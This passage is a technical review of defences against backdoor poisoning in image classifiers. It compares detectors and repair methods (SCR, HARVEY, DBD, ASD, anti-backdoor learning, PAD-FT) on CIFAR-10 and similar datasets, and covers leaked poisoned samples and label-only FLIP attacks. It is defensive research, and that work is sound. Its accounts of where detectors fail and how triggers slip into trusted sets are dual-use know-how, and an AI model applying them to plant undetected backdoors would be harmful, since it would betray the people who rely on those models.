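Semi-supervised fine-tuning is worth its extra complexity only if the suspect images are worth keeping. Some researchers argue that they are not, and others argue that the defender doesn't need to sort the whole training set. Zhao and Wressnegger provide the best evidence for discarding. After sorting CIFAR-10 accurately, they deleted the suspect images and trained normally on the rest. This gave slightly higher average accuracy than MixMatch on all the images and took a sixth of the time. Unlearning and model repair require less accurate sorting, or none, but their results vary more across attacks and studies.

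### Deleting what a precise detector finds

Yang and colleagues make the case for deletion with their detector, SCR. They first train a classifier on the poisoned data in the ordinary way, so it learns the backdoor. For each training image, they take the network's features, a list of numbers $h_i$, and rebuild that list as closely as possible from the features $h_j^r$ of 30 verified images with the same label. The part they cannot rebuild is the residual:

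$$r_i = h_i - \sum_j \alpha_{ij} h_j^r, \qquad \alpha_{ij} \ge 0, \quad \sum_j \alpha_{ij} = 1$$

SCR chooses the weights $\alpha_{ij}$ separately for each image. For a cat in an odd pose, it can give more weight to the verified cats that are most similar, so the residual is small. But no mixture of verified cats reproduces the features of a truck that has the square and is labelled "cat".

Clean images can also have large residuals, because 30 cat images cannot cover every pose. SCR therefore looks for a shift that many images in one class share. For each class, it fits two bell-shaped distributions to the residuals, one centred on zero and the other on a shift $u_c$. SCR treats a class as suspicious only if its shift is much larger than is typical of other classes. In a suspicious class, it measures how far each residual extends in the direction of the shift and flags images that exceed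 a limit derived from the verified images.

The class check keeps false alarms low. Without it, the average share of clean images wrongly flagged rose from at most 2% to between 47% and 63%, since even a clean class contains chance patterns. With it, SCR flagged nothing in three unpoisoned datasets, which addresses Li and colleagues' concern that filtering a clean dataset would waste good data.

SCR found an average of 99.7% of the poisoned samples across twelve attacks on CIFAR-10, and at least 98.2% in each attack. Yang and colleagues then deleted the flagged images and trained a new ResNet-18 on the rest. The table gives benign accuracy and attack success rate as percentages averaged over the attacks. Tiny ImageNet has 100,000 training images in 200 classes.

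| Training data | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original data, never poisoned | 94.97 / – | 74.54 / – | 62.96 / – |
| Poisoned data minus exactly the poisoned samples | 94.87 / 1.11 | 74.62 / 0.20 | 62.98 / 1.12 |
| Poisoned data minus what SCR flags | 94.61 / 0.54 | 74.75 / 0.08 | 63.11 / 0.12 |
| Poisoned data minus as many random samples from each class | 94.58 / 93.56 | 74.34 / 66.52 | 62.87 / 59.59 |

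Deleting the samples SCR flagged as suspicious lowered accuracy by at most 0.4 points compared with the unpoisoned data. Random deletion (last row) gave almost the same accuracy as SCR but left the backdoor in place, so benign accuracy alone is a poor measure of a filter's quality.

The averages hide a drop in accuracy on the target class. SCR wrongly flagged about 2% of the clean CIFAR-10 images, or roughly 950. If they all came from the target class, that class lost nearly a fifth of its 5,000 clean images. Accuracy on the target class was 92.95% after SCR, against 95.26% when Yang and colleagues removed exactly the poisoned samples. A model trained on fewer images of the target class also assigns fewer images from other classes to it, which may be why SCR's attack success rate is lower than that of perfect removal.

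SCR's detection gets worse when very few verified images are available. Its class check also assumes a single target label. If an attacker targeted many classes, the typical shift would rise and no class would stand out. Yang and colleagues leave that case for later work.

### What other filters missed

Before detectors like SCR, filtering had a poor reputation because the backdoor often survived retraining, as in Huang and colleagues' tests of spectral signatures. A filter must be very thorough to prevent this. At a 5% poisoning rate on CIFAR-10, removing 90% of the poisoned images still leaves 250, which were often enough to implant a backdoor in Li and colleagues' tests.

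Several newer detectors also fall short of this on some attacks. Yang and colleagues ran eight of them alongside SCR, and each found less than 80% of the poison in at least one attack on every dataset. SPECTRE, a successor to spectral signatures, was given the target class and the number of poisoned samples, but still found only 53.6% of the WaNet poison on CIFAR-10, missing about 1,160 images. SCAn, which models the variation that clean classes share, flagged almost no clean images but failed to identify the poisoned class in seven of the twelve attacks.

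These figures show how much poison each detector left behind, but not whether the backdoor survived, because Yang and colleagues retrained a model only after filtering with SCR. They also tested only attacks that succeeded more than 80% of the time against an undefended model.

### A reference model that holds the backdoor

Zhao and Wressnegger's method, HARVEY, requires no verified images. They argue that a backdoor is easier to learn than the task of recognising ten kinds of object, so a model that specialises in the backdoor should separate poisoned from clean images better than one that specialises in the clean task.

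HARVEY starts by training a network normally for 20 epochs and marking the half of the data with the lowest loss as probably poisoned. It then trains a new reference model over 20 rounds. In each round, the model trains for ten epochs on the most suspicious images, then spends one epoch unlearning the images that currently look clean by raising their loss instead of lowering it. The updated model sorts the whole dataset again, and the most suspicious half of its new suspects becomes the training data for the next round.

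HARVEY sorts the data by reverse cross-entropy, which Zhao and Wressnegger write as $C(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability the backdoored model gives to an image's label. The cut-off is $C/2$, so HARVEY flags an image as suspicious if $p$ is above 0.5. Because the loss cannot exceed $C$, the defender can choose the cut-off without knowing the attack.

By the last round, the reference model is so biased towards the backdoor that it also gives the target label to most real members of the target class. HARVEY therefore scores the suspected images again with the reference model from the first round, which can still partly distinguish the ordinary classes, and moves those with a high loss back to the clean set. It deletes the remaining suspected images and trains a final network on the clean set with ordinary cross-entropy.

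With HARVEY, a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 averaged 93.56% accuracy over six attacks, compared with 93.73% without a defence, and the average attack success rate was 0.85%. On Tiny ImageNet, average accuracy was 57.08% with HARVEY and 57.02% without a defence, and the attack success rate was 0.11%.

Deleting suspected images can preserve accuracy even when many of them are clean. Under the patch attack at a 10% poisoning rate, HARVEY flagged all 5,000 poisoned images, but only 55.7% of the images it flagged were poisoned. Deleting every flagged image also removed about 4,000 clean images, or 9% of the clean data, and accuracy fell by less than half a point.

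Zhao and Wressnegger also tried keeping the suspect samples without their labels and using MixMatch for the final training. The table gives benign accuracy and attack success rate on CIFAR-10, in per cent.

| Final training | Patch | Blended | Input-aware | WaNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the suspects, train on the rest | 93.3 / 0.6 | 93.4 / 0.6 | 93.1 / 0.8 | 93.6 / 1.2 |
| Keep the suspects unlabelled, use MixMatch | 92.4 / 0.1 | 94.1 / 0.2 | 92.9 / 0.2 | 92.4 / 0.5 |

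MixMatch was more accurate only on the blended attack, and its average accuracy was 0.4 points lower. It reduced the attack success rate, but rates this low may already reflect ordinary mistakes. The accuracy result is the most direct evidence against semi-supervised fine-tuning, but it conflicts with the 1.2 to 1.8 points that Zhu and colleagues gained by adding unlabelled images to their two-network defence. The two studies sorted and blended images differently, so they do not show when unlabelled images stop helping.

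HARVEY's accuracy depends heavily on the sorting rule. When Zhao and Wressnegger replaced reverse cross-entropy with ordinary cross-entropy and a cut-off of 5.0, accuracy dropped by between 3.5 and 9.5 points. They credit reverse cross-entropy with the better separation, but the cut-off explains much of the difference. With a cut-off of 5.0, this version kept only images whose label had a probability $p$ below $e^{-5}$, or 0.7%, under the reference model. A cut-off of $\log 2$, about 0.69, would give exactly the same split as reverse cross-entropy for any given model. The results for symmetric cross-entropy are harder to explain. With the weights that Zhao and Wressnegger quote, a cut-off of 5.0 corresponds to $p$ of about 0.57, close to HARVEY's own 0.5, yet accuracy still fell by up to 3.7 points.

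### Unlearning a small part of the poison

Anti-backdoor learning, the method of Li and colleagues, avoids the need to find all the poison. It first trains the network for 20 epochs with a modified loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{LGA} = \mathrm{sign}(\ell_{ce} - \gamma)\cdot \ell_{ce}$$

Training lowers an image's cross-entropy when it is above the threshold $\gamma$ and flips the sign of the loss to raise it when it is below. This keeps the loss of ordinary images near $\gamma$, but the network learns poisoned images so fast that their loss drops well below it. The defender then isolates the 1% of the dataset with the lowest loss, which is 500 images on CIFAR-10.

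Next, the network trains on the other 99%, which may still contain most of the poison. In the last few epochs, it unlearns the isolated images. An ordinary training step changes the weights $\theta$ in the direction that lowers the loss, and unlearning reverses that step:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\, \nabla_\theta\, \ell_{ce}(\text{isolated images})$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets the step size. The method relies on all the poisoned images sharing the trigger, so that the model classifies them by the same rule. At a 5% poisoning rate, at least 2,000 of the 2,500 poisoned images stay outside the isolated set, but raising the loss on the 500 or fewer inside it can destroy the rule for all of them.

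Unlearning works well when nearly all the isolated images are poisoned, but otherwise it damages the model. In Gao and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, accuracy after anti-backdoor learning was 93.8% under the patch attack and 93.4% under the input-aware attack, but only 84.1% under WaNet and 82.7% under the reflection attack. They attribute the two lower figures to clean images in the isolated set, which harmed the classifier when they were unlearned. Average accuracy over six attacks was 88.7%, with an attack success rate of 2.1%.

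Zhao and Wressnegger measured almost the same average accuracy, 88.5%, but a higher average attack success rate of 11.2%, mostly because WaNet still succeeded 55.8% of the time. With a ResNet-18 on the traffic-sign dataset GTSRB, they found that the blended attack succeeded 97.7% of the time and WaNet 99.9%, while Gao and colleagues found at most 0.5% for either attack. Both studies tuned the method's settings and reported the best result. They used different poisoning rates, 10% and 5%, which may explain the gap.

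The threshold $\gamma$ needs tuning for each attack. If it is too small, the backdoor survives, and if it is too large, the network learns the ordinary images less well.

### Why a low loss can mean opposite things

Anti-backdoor learning and HARVEY treat a low loss as a sign of poison, while DBD treats it as a sign of a clean sample. Both can be correct because an image's loss depends on the features the network has learned as well as the label.

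When a network trains on all the labels from the start, the false labels shape its features, and it soon fits the label "cat" almost exactly for a truck with the square. In DBD, Huang and colleagues learn features without labels and then freeze them. These features place that truck among the other trucks, so the last layers cannot easily fit the label "cat" without misclassifying ordinary trucks.

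| Defence | How the scoring network learned | How the defence reads a low loss |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-backdoor learning | On all the labels from the start | Poisoned |
| HARVEY | On the suspects' labels, while unlearning the others | Poisoned |
| DBD | Features without labels, then the last layers on all labels | Clean |
| ASD, first two stages | On trusted labels only | Clean |
| PAD-FT | On all the labels, to the end of training | Clean |

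A low loss generally suggests that an image is poisoned if the untrusted labels influenced the network's features, and clean otherwise. ASD uses both signals, and its last stage briefly trains a copy of the model on all the labels and treats the images whose loss falls fastest as suspect.

A defender who splits the training data by loss can end up trusting poisoned samples without noticing. Zhao and Wressnegger ran DBD on Tiny ImageNet with 10% of the data poisoned, and under the patch attack it put more than 99% of the poisoned images in the trusted half. Every attack they tried on that dataset succeeded 100% of the time despite the defence. They attribute the failure to the difficulty of learning ordinary features on Tiny ImageNet, which mixes the losses of clean and poisoned samples. But mixed losses would split the poisoned images about evenly between the two halves. The result suggests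 instead that poisoned images had lower losses than clean ones, perhaps because the SimCLR features had captured the trigger. Another possible reason is that a tenth of the dataset had the same false label, and weak last layers tend to favour a common label.

PAD-FT is unusual among the methods in the table because it trains its network on all the labels but still uses low loss as a sign that an image is clean.

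### Repairing the model with verified images

Repair methods need only verified images, not the training data or a way to sort it. The simplest is plain *fine-tuning*, which continues to train the backdoored model on these images. The model already classifies most of them correctly, so training changes it little. Because none of the images contain the trigger, training also doesn't penalize the model's response to it.

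Fine-pruning and neural attention distillation are both meant to overcome this. Fine-pruning removes neurons before fine-tuning, while neural attention distillation trains the backdoored model to respond to the same parts of each image as a fine-tuned copy does. Gao and colleagues compared both with anti-backdoor learning and their own method, ASD. The table gives benign accuracy and attack success rate as percentages, averaged over six attacks.

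| Defence | Verified images on CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB | ImageNet subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 94.2 / 99.4 | 97.4 / 99.9 | 80.0 / 90.1 |
| Fine-pruning | 2,500 | 91.5 / 75.8 | 90.0 / 31.5 | 64.2 / 38.1 |
| Neural attention distillation | 2,500 | 83.5 / 5.3 | 80.5 / 22.1 | 64.0 / 1.5 |
| Anti-backdoor learning | 0 | 88.7 / 2.1 | 95.9 / 0.6 | 80.2 / 0.5 |
| ASD | 100 | 93.3 / 1.1 | 97.0 / 0.1 | 82.7 / 0.3 |

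On CIFAR-10, fine-pruning preserved more accuracy but usually left the backdoor working, while distillation mostly removed the backdoor but lowered accuracy by almost eleven points. Both lowered accuracy by about 16 points on the ImageNet subset, where 5% of the data is only about 65 images per class. Gao and colleagues had an interest in ASD coming out ahead, but they searched for the best settings for the three competing methods and used one setting per dataset for ASD.

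Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation*, also tested fine-pruning on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 and 5% clean data, and their results are the reverse of Gao and colleagues' on all four shared attacks:

| Attack success rate after fine-pruning | Patch | Blended | WaNet | Input-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
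| Gao and colleagues | 1.8 | 77.1 | 98.6 | 98.1 |
| Iwahana and colleagues | 100.0 | 14.0 | 0.8 | 0.3 |

The two groups used different poisoning rates and target classes, but it is not obvious why these differences would reverse the order. In fine-pruning, the amount of pruning and the length of the fine-tuning probably affect which attacks survive. One group's results are weak evidence of how the method will perform against an unknown attack.

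Iwahana and colleagues' own method estimates what the trigger does to the network and then trains the network to withstand it. They use the features $\hat{x}_i$ that the last layer receives for each verified image. For each class $k$, they look for the shortest vector $s_k$ that, when added to the features of any verified image, makes the network choose class $k$:

$$(w_k - w_j)^\top(\hat{x}_i + s_k) \ge 0 \quad \text{for every other class } j \text{ and every image } i$$

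The last layer scores class $k$ using a weight vector $w_k$. A backdoor makes it easy to push any image into the target class, so that class's vector should be unusually short. On CIFAR-10, its length was 2.3 to 2.9 standard deviations below the class average in all six attacks, while the next shortest was never more than 0.6 below. In a model with no backdoor, the shortest vector was 1.5 standard deviations below the average.

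The second step is fine-tuning with two losses. With $p$ now standing for the target class, they minimise

$$\ell\big(f(x_i), y_i\big) + \beta\,\ell\big(\mathrm{Softmax}(W^\top(\hat{x}_i + s_p) + b),\, y_i\big)$$

where $W$ and $b$ are the last layer's weights and offsets, and $\beta$ sets the balance between the terms. The first term preserves ordinary accuracy. The second adds the attacker's push to a clean image's features and still requires the correct label, which gives the network the counterexamples that plain fine-tuning lacks.

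The method cut the average attack success rate on CIFAR-10 from 99.7% to 2.4%, while accuracy fell from 93.7% to 92.2%. FT-SAM, an older method that fine-tunes the model towards weights at which small changes barely raise the loss, did slightly better, with 92.9% accuracy and a 2.0% success rate. On GTSRB, however, the patch attack still succeeded 100% of the time after FT-SAM, and the average across attacks was 34.1%, against 2.4% for the new method. The main advantage of Iwahana and colleagues' method is therefore consistency. But they chose the cut-off for a suspiciously short vector separately for each dataset, at 2.0 standard deviations for CIFAR-10 and 3.5 for Tiny ImageNet. A defender with a new dataset would have to choose a cut-off without a backdoored model for comparison.

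### A clean set chosen from the poisoned data

A defender who has the poisoned training data but no verified images could try to pick clean ones from it. In *PAD-FT*, Xu, Gu and Sakurai (2024) compute the symmetric cross-entropy loss of every training image on the finished, backdoored model and keep the images with the lowest loss in each class, 2,500 in all. Because a trigger tends to cause unusually high activations, they then cap each layer's activations as low as possible while keeping the model's outputs on the chosen images close to the original ones. Finally, they fine-tune only the last layer, combining symmetric cross-entropy with a loss that rewards the same prediction for an image and an altered copy.

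The selection rule conflicts with the evidence on loss, since a fully trained backdoored model usually gives poisoned images a very low loss. The equal quota for each class probably limits the damage. In a poison-label attack, all the poisoned images have the target label, so the other nine classes of CIFAR-10 contain none. Even if every image chosen for the target class were poisoned, they would make up only 250 of the 2,500 selected, or 10%. On CIFAR-100 the worst case is 25 images, or 1%.

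PAD-FT is simple, but it reduces accuracy. On CIFAR-10, averaged over three attacks at two poisoning rates, it cut the attack success rate to 8.1%, but accuracy fell from 92.3% to 84.2%. On CIFAR-100, the attack success rate fell to 0.2% and accuracy fell from 69.9% to 58.1%. Limiting the activations alone had already cut the CIFAR-100 success rate to 0.3% and left accuracy at 64.6%, so fine-tuning the last layer lowered accuracy by another 6.5 points with almost no gain in security. Xu and colleagues say PAD-FT needs very little computation but give no run times.

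### Choosing between the approaches

The approaches differ mainly in the sorting errors they tolerate, the verified images they need and the computing time they take. The first three times below, all for CIFAR-10, come from Zhao and Wressnegger, whose ordinary training run took 0.52 hours. The last, also for CIFAR-10, is calculated from Iwahana and colleagues' settings.

| Approach | What the sorting must achieve | Verified images | Time |
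|---|---|---|---|
| Delete and retrain (HARVEY) | Find nearly all the poison and keep most clean images | None | 0.95 hours |
| Unlearn (anti-backdoor learning) | Find a small set that is almost all poison | None | 0.56 hours |
| Keep without labels (DBD) | Keep nearly all the poison out of the trusted set | None | 19.25 hours |
| Repair (Iwahana and colleagues) | No sorting | 2,500 | Equivalent to 2.5 epochs on the full dataset |

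As in Gao and colleagues' timings, DBD's figure includes 1,000 epochs of SimCLR instead of 100, so a fair one would be much lower.

Deletion should win when the detector finds almost all the poison and wrongly flags no more than about a tenth of the clean images. Under the patch attack, HARVEY deleted nearly 4,000 clean images, which lowered accuracy by half a point, and MixMatch did not recover more on average. A few hundred verified images strengthen the case for deletion because SCR can use them to sort the data. With 300 verified images, SCR lost 0.4 points on CIFAR-10, while Iwahana and colleagues' method and FT-SAM lost between 0.9 and 1.5 with 2,500. These losses come from different studies, but they suggest that a defender who has the training data should use verified images to sort it rather than to repair the model.

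Semi-supervised training is the better choice when the detector can keep the trusted set clean only by flagging much of the clean data as suspect. For instance, deleting the half of the data that DBD treats as suspect would do far more harm than HARVEY's mistakes. Semi-supervised training becomes better somewhere between flagging a tenth and flagging half of the clean data, but the exact point is unknown because none of these studies varied the detector's precision while keeping the rest of the training fixed.

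Unlearning suits a defender who has little computing time and can confidently identify a few hundred poisoned images but not the rest. It takes barely longer than ordinary training. However, a single badly chosen setting can leave the backdoor in place or lower accuracy by ten points, and trying six settings uses up the time saved.

Repair is the natural choice when the defender has only the finished model, or when retraining would take too much computation. Fine-tuning for 50 epochs on 2,500 images takes about a fortieth of the computation of the 100 epochs that trained the model. This reduction would matter most for large models, but these tests used small image networks. Without verified images, a defender could use PAD-FT, but it loses eight points on CIFAR-10 and twelve on CIFAR-100, so retraining is preferable whenever the training data and computing time are available.

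## Mislabelled samples that stay in the trusted set

Every defence that keeps suspect images depends on a trusted set with correct labels, but no rule sorts the samples perfectly. Some poisoned samples, called *leaked samples*, stay in the trusted set with their labels intact, and the network trains on them as if they were genuine. On CIFAR-10, DBD leaked between 6 and 38 samples, too few to create a backdoor, but in other tests it failed completely. Such sudden failures probably happen because a network that has begun to learn the trigger also begins to select triggered images for its trusted set.

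### Leaked samples in DBD

Huang and colleagues counted the poisoned samples among the 25,000 in DBD's trusted set after its second stage. The patch, blended and WaNet attacks poison 2,500 images each, and the clean-label attack poisons 1,250.

| Attack | Leaked samples | Share of the trusted set | Share of all poisoned samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 8 | 0.03% | 0.3% |
| Blended | 6 | 0.02% | 0.2% |
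| WaNet | 38 | 0.15% | 1.5% |
| Clean-label | 13 | 0.05% | 1.0% |

A random half of the data would contain 1,250 poisoned samples under each of the first three attacks and 625 under the clean-label attack. DBD's ranking let through 30 to 200 times fewer.

Without a defence, a backdoor needs only slightly more than this. *Stealthy Backdoor Attack via Confidence-driven Sampling* (2023) reports that 50 poisoned images, or 0.1% of CIFAR-10, gave a patch attack a success rate of 91.8% on a ResNet-18, and 500 images gave 98.4%. The attacker in that study picks images near the boundary between classes, where poisoned samples are harder to detect.

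WaNet's 38 leaked samples are a larger share of DBD's trusted set than those 50 images are of CIFAR-10, yet WaNet succeeded only 0.39% of the time against DBD. A warp is probably harder to learn than a patch. The other 2,462 warped images also stay in training without their labels, and whenever the network predicts their true classes, they become counterexamples to the rule it learns from the leaked samples. Huang and colleagues did not test either explanation.

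### Number or share

Adding clean samples to the trusted set lowers the share of leaked poisoned samples but not their number, so it helps only if the share determines whether a backdoor forms.

The best evidence on the effect of leftover mislabelled samples comes from outside backdoor defence. *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (2021) studies contrastive models, which learn by matching pairs of inputs. With 300 poisoned examples, the attack worked equally well on 50,000 training samples and on 3 million, although the poisoned share fell from 0.6% to 0.01%. With 75 poisoned examples, the success rate stayed high up to a million samples and then dropped. Over a wide range, the number of poisoned examples therefore mattered more than their share, and adding training data weakened the attack only when the poison was very sparse.

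If this carried over to classifiers, 38 leaked samples would be about as dangerous among 25,000 trusted samples as among 5,000. But the study used no sorting and no pseudo-labels that could counteract the leaked samples. Settling the question would require planting a known number of poisoned samples in trusted sets of different sizes, which neither Huang and colleagues nor Gao and colleagues did.

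A lower poisoning rate did not make sorting easier for ASD. In Gao and colleagues' tests, the blended attack succeeded 3.9% of the time when 1% of the data was poisoned and 1.6% of the time at 5%. For WaNet, the figures were 3.6% and 1.7%. These differences are small and may be noise, but they would also fit how ASD's last stage works. The temporary copy learns a rarer trigger less well in its one epoch, so more poisoned samples look trustworthy.

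### How large the trusted set can be

Wrongly accepting a poisoned image into the trusted set does more harm than wrongly rejecting a clean one, because the network then trains on a false label. A rejected clean image loses only its label, which MixMatch can often predict. This is a reason to keep the trusted set small, and DBD stayed fairly accurate when the set held 30% of the data.

A larger trusted set is more likely to contain poisoned samples. At a 5% poisoning rate, 47,500 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training samples are clean, so a trusted set larger than 95% of the data must contain poisoned samples even if the ranking is perfect. At a 20% rate, the limit is 80%. The limit is lower in practice because hard clean samples mix with poisoned ones near the cut-off. The defender does not know the poisoning rate, so trusting half of the data is a cautious choice that still leaves plenty of labels.

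Huang and colleagues report an attack success rate close to zero at every trusted-set size, so they do not show how large the set must be to bring the backdoor back. Gao and colleagues also varied the share of data that ASD trusts in its last two stages, and the attack success rate stayed below about 5%.

### DBD's failures in an independent comparison

Gao and colleagues ran DBD against six attacks on each of four datasets. In 19 of the 24 cases, the attack success rate was 2.5% or lower. WaNet succeeded 9.8% of the time on the ImageNet subset, and DBD failed completely in the remaining four cases. Each table cell gives benign accuracy, then attack success rate, in per cent.

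| Dataset and attack | Undefended | DBD | ASD |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, input-aware | 94.2 / 100 | 91.6 / 100 | 93.2 / 1.3 |
| GTSRB, input-aware | 97.3 / 100 | 90.9 / 100 | 96.9 / 0 |
| GTSRB, blended | 97.2 / 99.4 | 91.5 / 99.9 | 97.1 / 0.3 |
| ImageNet subset, blended | 82.5 / 99.5 | 82.3 / 100 | 82.5 / 0.2 |

The defender cannot detect these failures from benign accuracy. On CIFAR-10, DBD had a benign accuracy of 91.6% when it failed and between 90.6% and 92.3% when it worked.

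The type of trigger does not explain the failures either. The input-aware attack succeeded against DBD on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB but never on the ImageNet subset. The blended attack failed on CIFAR-10 but succeeded every time on the ImageNet subset. Huang and colleagues had measured a success rate of 0.16% for the blended attack on their own ImageNet subset, using the same kind of trigger at the same strength.

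Gao and colleagues blame DBD's second stage, which trains the last layers for ten epochs on every label, including the false ones, but they did not test this by removing or changing the stage. They report that the "split rate" of poisoned samples into the trusted set under the input-aware attack reached 9.2% for DBD and 1.1% for ASD. They do not make clear whether 9.2% is a share of the trusted set (2,300 samples) or of the poisoned samples (230). Either number could plausibly create a backdoor. But the figure is the maximum over the whole defence, and a network that already has a backdoor will put poisoned samples in the trusted set, so these samples could be a result of the backdoor as well as its cause.

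Other results suggest that the second stage alone is not enough to cause a failure. DBD trained the last layers in the same way in the 19 cases where it worked. The version of ASD that starts from ImageNet images also trains the last layer on every poisoned label for one epoch, yet it withstood all four attacks.

The features beneath those layers may matter more. If the SimCLR features represent the trigger clearly, the last layers can easily link it to the target label. Gao and colleagues trained SimCLR for 1,000 epochs instead of 100, which may have given the network more opportunity to learn the trigger. Zhao and Wressnegger also trained for 1,000 epochs, and DBD failed in all their tests on Tiny ImageNet. However, Huang and colleagues used 1,000 epochs in their early experiments too, and under the patch attack the poisoned images still lay near their true classes. Running DBD with 100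 and 1,000 epochs of SimCLR training on the input-aware attack would test this explanation.

### Poisoned images among the verified ones

If ASD's 100 verified images mistakenly include a poisoned one, its trusted set contains poison from the first epoch. Gao and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with one to four poisoned images among the 100. The table gives the attack success rate in per cent.

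| Poisoned images among the 100 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 1.2 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Blended | 1.6 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 0.8 | 99.9 |
| WaNet | 1.7 | 1.4 | 2.2 | 4.1 | 5.4 |
| Clean-label | 0.9 | 1.3 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 98.9 |

With up to three poisoned images, ASD worked against all four attacks. With four, the blended and clean-label attacks succeeded almost every time, while benign accuracy stayed at about 93%. Every poisoned image has the label "cat", so if each class keeps ten verified images, four poisoned ones make up 40% of the verified cat images. Gao and colleagues do not report repeated runs for this experiment, so the threshold may vary between runs.

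Other defences tolerate less contamination. In *META-SIFT*, Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) tested several that rely on a small clean set. One detector, which looks for unusual frequencies in images, caught 99.95% of the poison with 100 clean images but only 3.11% when one of the 100 was poisoned. I-BAU, a repair method, cut the attack success rate on GTSRB from 97.4% to 12.58% with 1,000 clean images, but only to 81.82% when eight of them were poisoned. I-BAU adds a trigger to some of the clean images and trains the model to ignore it, but poisoned images in the set train the model to respond to the attacker's trigger.

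A defender who verifies images by eye can easily make such a mistake under a clean-label attack. Zeng and colleagues found that people were good at spotting false labels but still missed many. When an attack altered the images slightly and left the labels correct, people did little better than random selection. In Gao and colleagues' clean-label attack, a quarter of the cats are poisoned. If a defender chose ten cats from that dataset and could not tell which were poisoned, the chance of including four or more, the number at which ASD failed, would be about 22%.

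Zeng and colleagues propose selecting the clean set automatically by dividing the data so that a model trained on one part does as badly as possible on the other. They assume that poisoning makes the two parts differ. They report that the selected images were all clean under many attacks. ASD could start from such a set, although Gao and colleagues did not try it.

### How one early error grows

A poisoned image that leaks into the trusted set tends to stay there, as mislabelled images do under ordinary label noise. It also leads to other poisoned images being added, because they all share a trigger.

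In ASD, the four poisoned images would stay in the trusted set for the first 60 epochs, because ASD never removes verified images during that stage. The network would learn from them that the trigger indicates a cat. This would lower its loss on the other poisoned images, which also have the trigger and the label "cat". When ASD next added the lowest-loss images in each class, some of the new "cats" would be triggered trucks and ships. These would strengthen the link between the trigger and the label, so more poisoned images would qualify at the next sort. After 60 epochs, the trusted set becomes the lowest-loss half of the dataset, which has room for all 2,500 poisoned images.

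This could also explain the jump between three and four poisoned images. The error dies out if each leaked sample brings in, on average, less than one new poisoned sample at the next sort, and spreads if it brings in more than one. Each extra sample helps the model learn the trigger a little better and raises this ratio, so one more image can push it above one. Gao and colleagues did not measure the ratio.

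The same thing can happen when all the verified images are clean. With one verified image per class, WaNet succeeded 99.7% of the time, and the blended attack almost as often. The first poisoned samples must have entered through the sorting, which relied on a network trained with ten labelled images. ASD also failed when Gao and colleagues skipped the first stage. Skipping it in effect splits the dataset at random, so the trusted half keeps the original poisoning rate.

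ASD's last stage probably cannot undo the damage. If the model already has the backdoor, the losses on poisoned samples are near zero before the temporary copy starts to train. They can hardly fall further, so the split by loss reduction puts these samples in the trusted set. DBD has a similar weakness. It re-sorts the data by loss after every epoch, which corrects mistakes only until the network learns the backdoor, and then preserves them. This would explain why DBD's 24 results are nearly all either close to 0% or close to 100%.

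### Poison with correct labels

DBD and the first two stages of ASD test whether a label fits its image, but in a clean-label attack the poisoned images have correct labels. These methods can still catch a poisoned image if the attacker's distortions make it look unlike others in its class to the network. Smaller distortions make poisoned images harder to find, but also make the network less likely to rely on the trigger.

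Only 13 clean-label poisoned samples entered DBD's trusted set, but this does not show that DBD can detect them. Huang and colleagues also ranked the images labelled "cat" by loss. Of the 2,250 with the highest loss, 32.5% were poisoned, not much more than the 25% expected by chance. Under WaNet, the same test gave 97.5%. In the clean-label case, the other 2,750 cats included 518 poisoned images, yet only 13 entered the trusted set. Either the cats with the very lowest loss were nearly all clean, or the trusted half contained few cats of any kind. The second is plausible because cat is one of the hardest classes and DBD ranks all the classes together. If so, a clean-label attack on an easier class might put many more poisoned samples in the trusted set.

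Other sorting rules can do worse than chance. Zeng and colleagues tested a rule that treats low-loss samples as poison, as anti-backdoor learning does. Under Narcissus, a clean-label attack, 82% of the samples the rule selected as clean were clean, compared with 90% for a random choice.

Leaked clean-label samples are also harder to counteract, because every triggered training image in a clean-label attack is a cat, so none of them contradicts the attacker's rule. In a poison-label attack, some triggered trucks stay in the suspect set, and the network may label them correctly, which does contradict the rule.

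### Backdoors made of labels alone

An attacker can also leave every image untouched and change only labels. *Label Poisoning is All You Need* (2023) introduced such an attack, called FLIP, and tested it on three datasets and four network architectures. FLIP first trains networks on an ordinary backdoored dataset and records how their weights change. It then looks for labels that would cause similar weight changes in a network trained on the clean images, and changes the labels that matter most.

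*Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, from October 2026, examines how well a defender can find those labels on CIFAR-10. Changing 1,500 labels (3%) made a ResNet-32 classify 99.7% of triggered trucks as deer, and benign accuracy fell from 92.6% to 89.5%. The study's success rates count only triggered images from one source class, so they are not directly comparable with those above.

The study applied the same test, which counts how many of an image's 20 nearest neighbours have a different label, to different sets of features. On an attack that turns dogs into cats, the test scored 0.546 with features from the poisoned network, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It scored 0.967 with features from DINOv2, a public network trained on web images without labels, and 0.995 with features from the same ResNet-32 trained on correct labels. The poisoned network's features worked poorly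 because the network had already fitted the false labels.

A second test compares an image's features $h$ with the average features $m_k$ of each class $k$. If the image's current label is $y$, its score is

$$s = \max_k \; h^\top (m_k - m_y)$$

The score is zero if the image matches its own class best and rises as another class matches better. In the truck attack, this test with DINOv2 features wrongly flagged 69 correct labels while catching 90% of the changed ones, and ranking by the poisoned network's loss wrongly flagged 14,382. In the dog attack, the figures were 2,082 and 29,393.

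These results support learning features without labels before checking the labels, as DBD does. But DBD learns its features from the 50,000 training images alone, and a classifier on those features is only about 82% accurate, while a nearest-neighbour classifier on DINOv2 features reaches 96.3% on CIFAR-10. With DBD, the trusted set would probably contain more samples whose labels were changed to a similar class. DINOv2's advantage may be smaller on medical scans or other images unlike those on the web.

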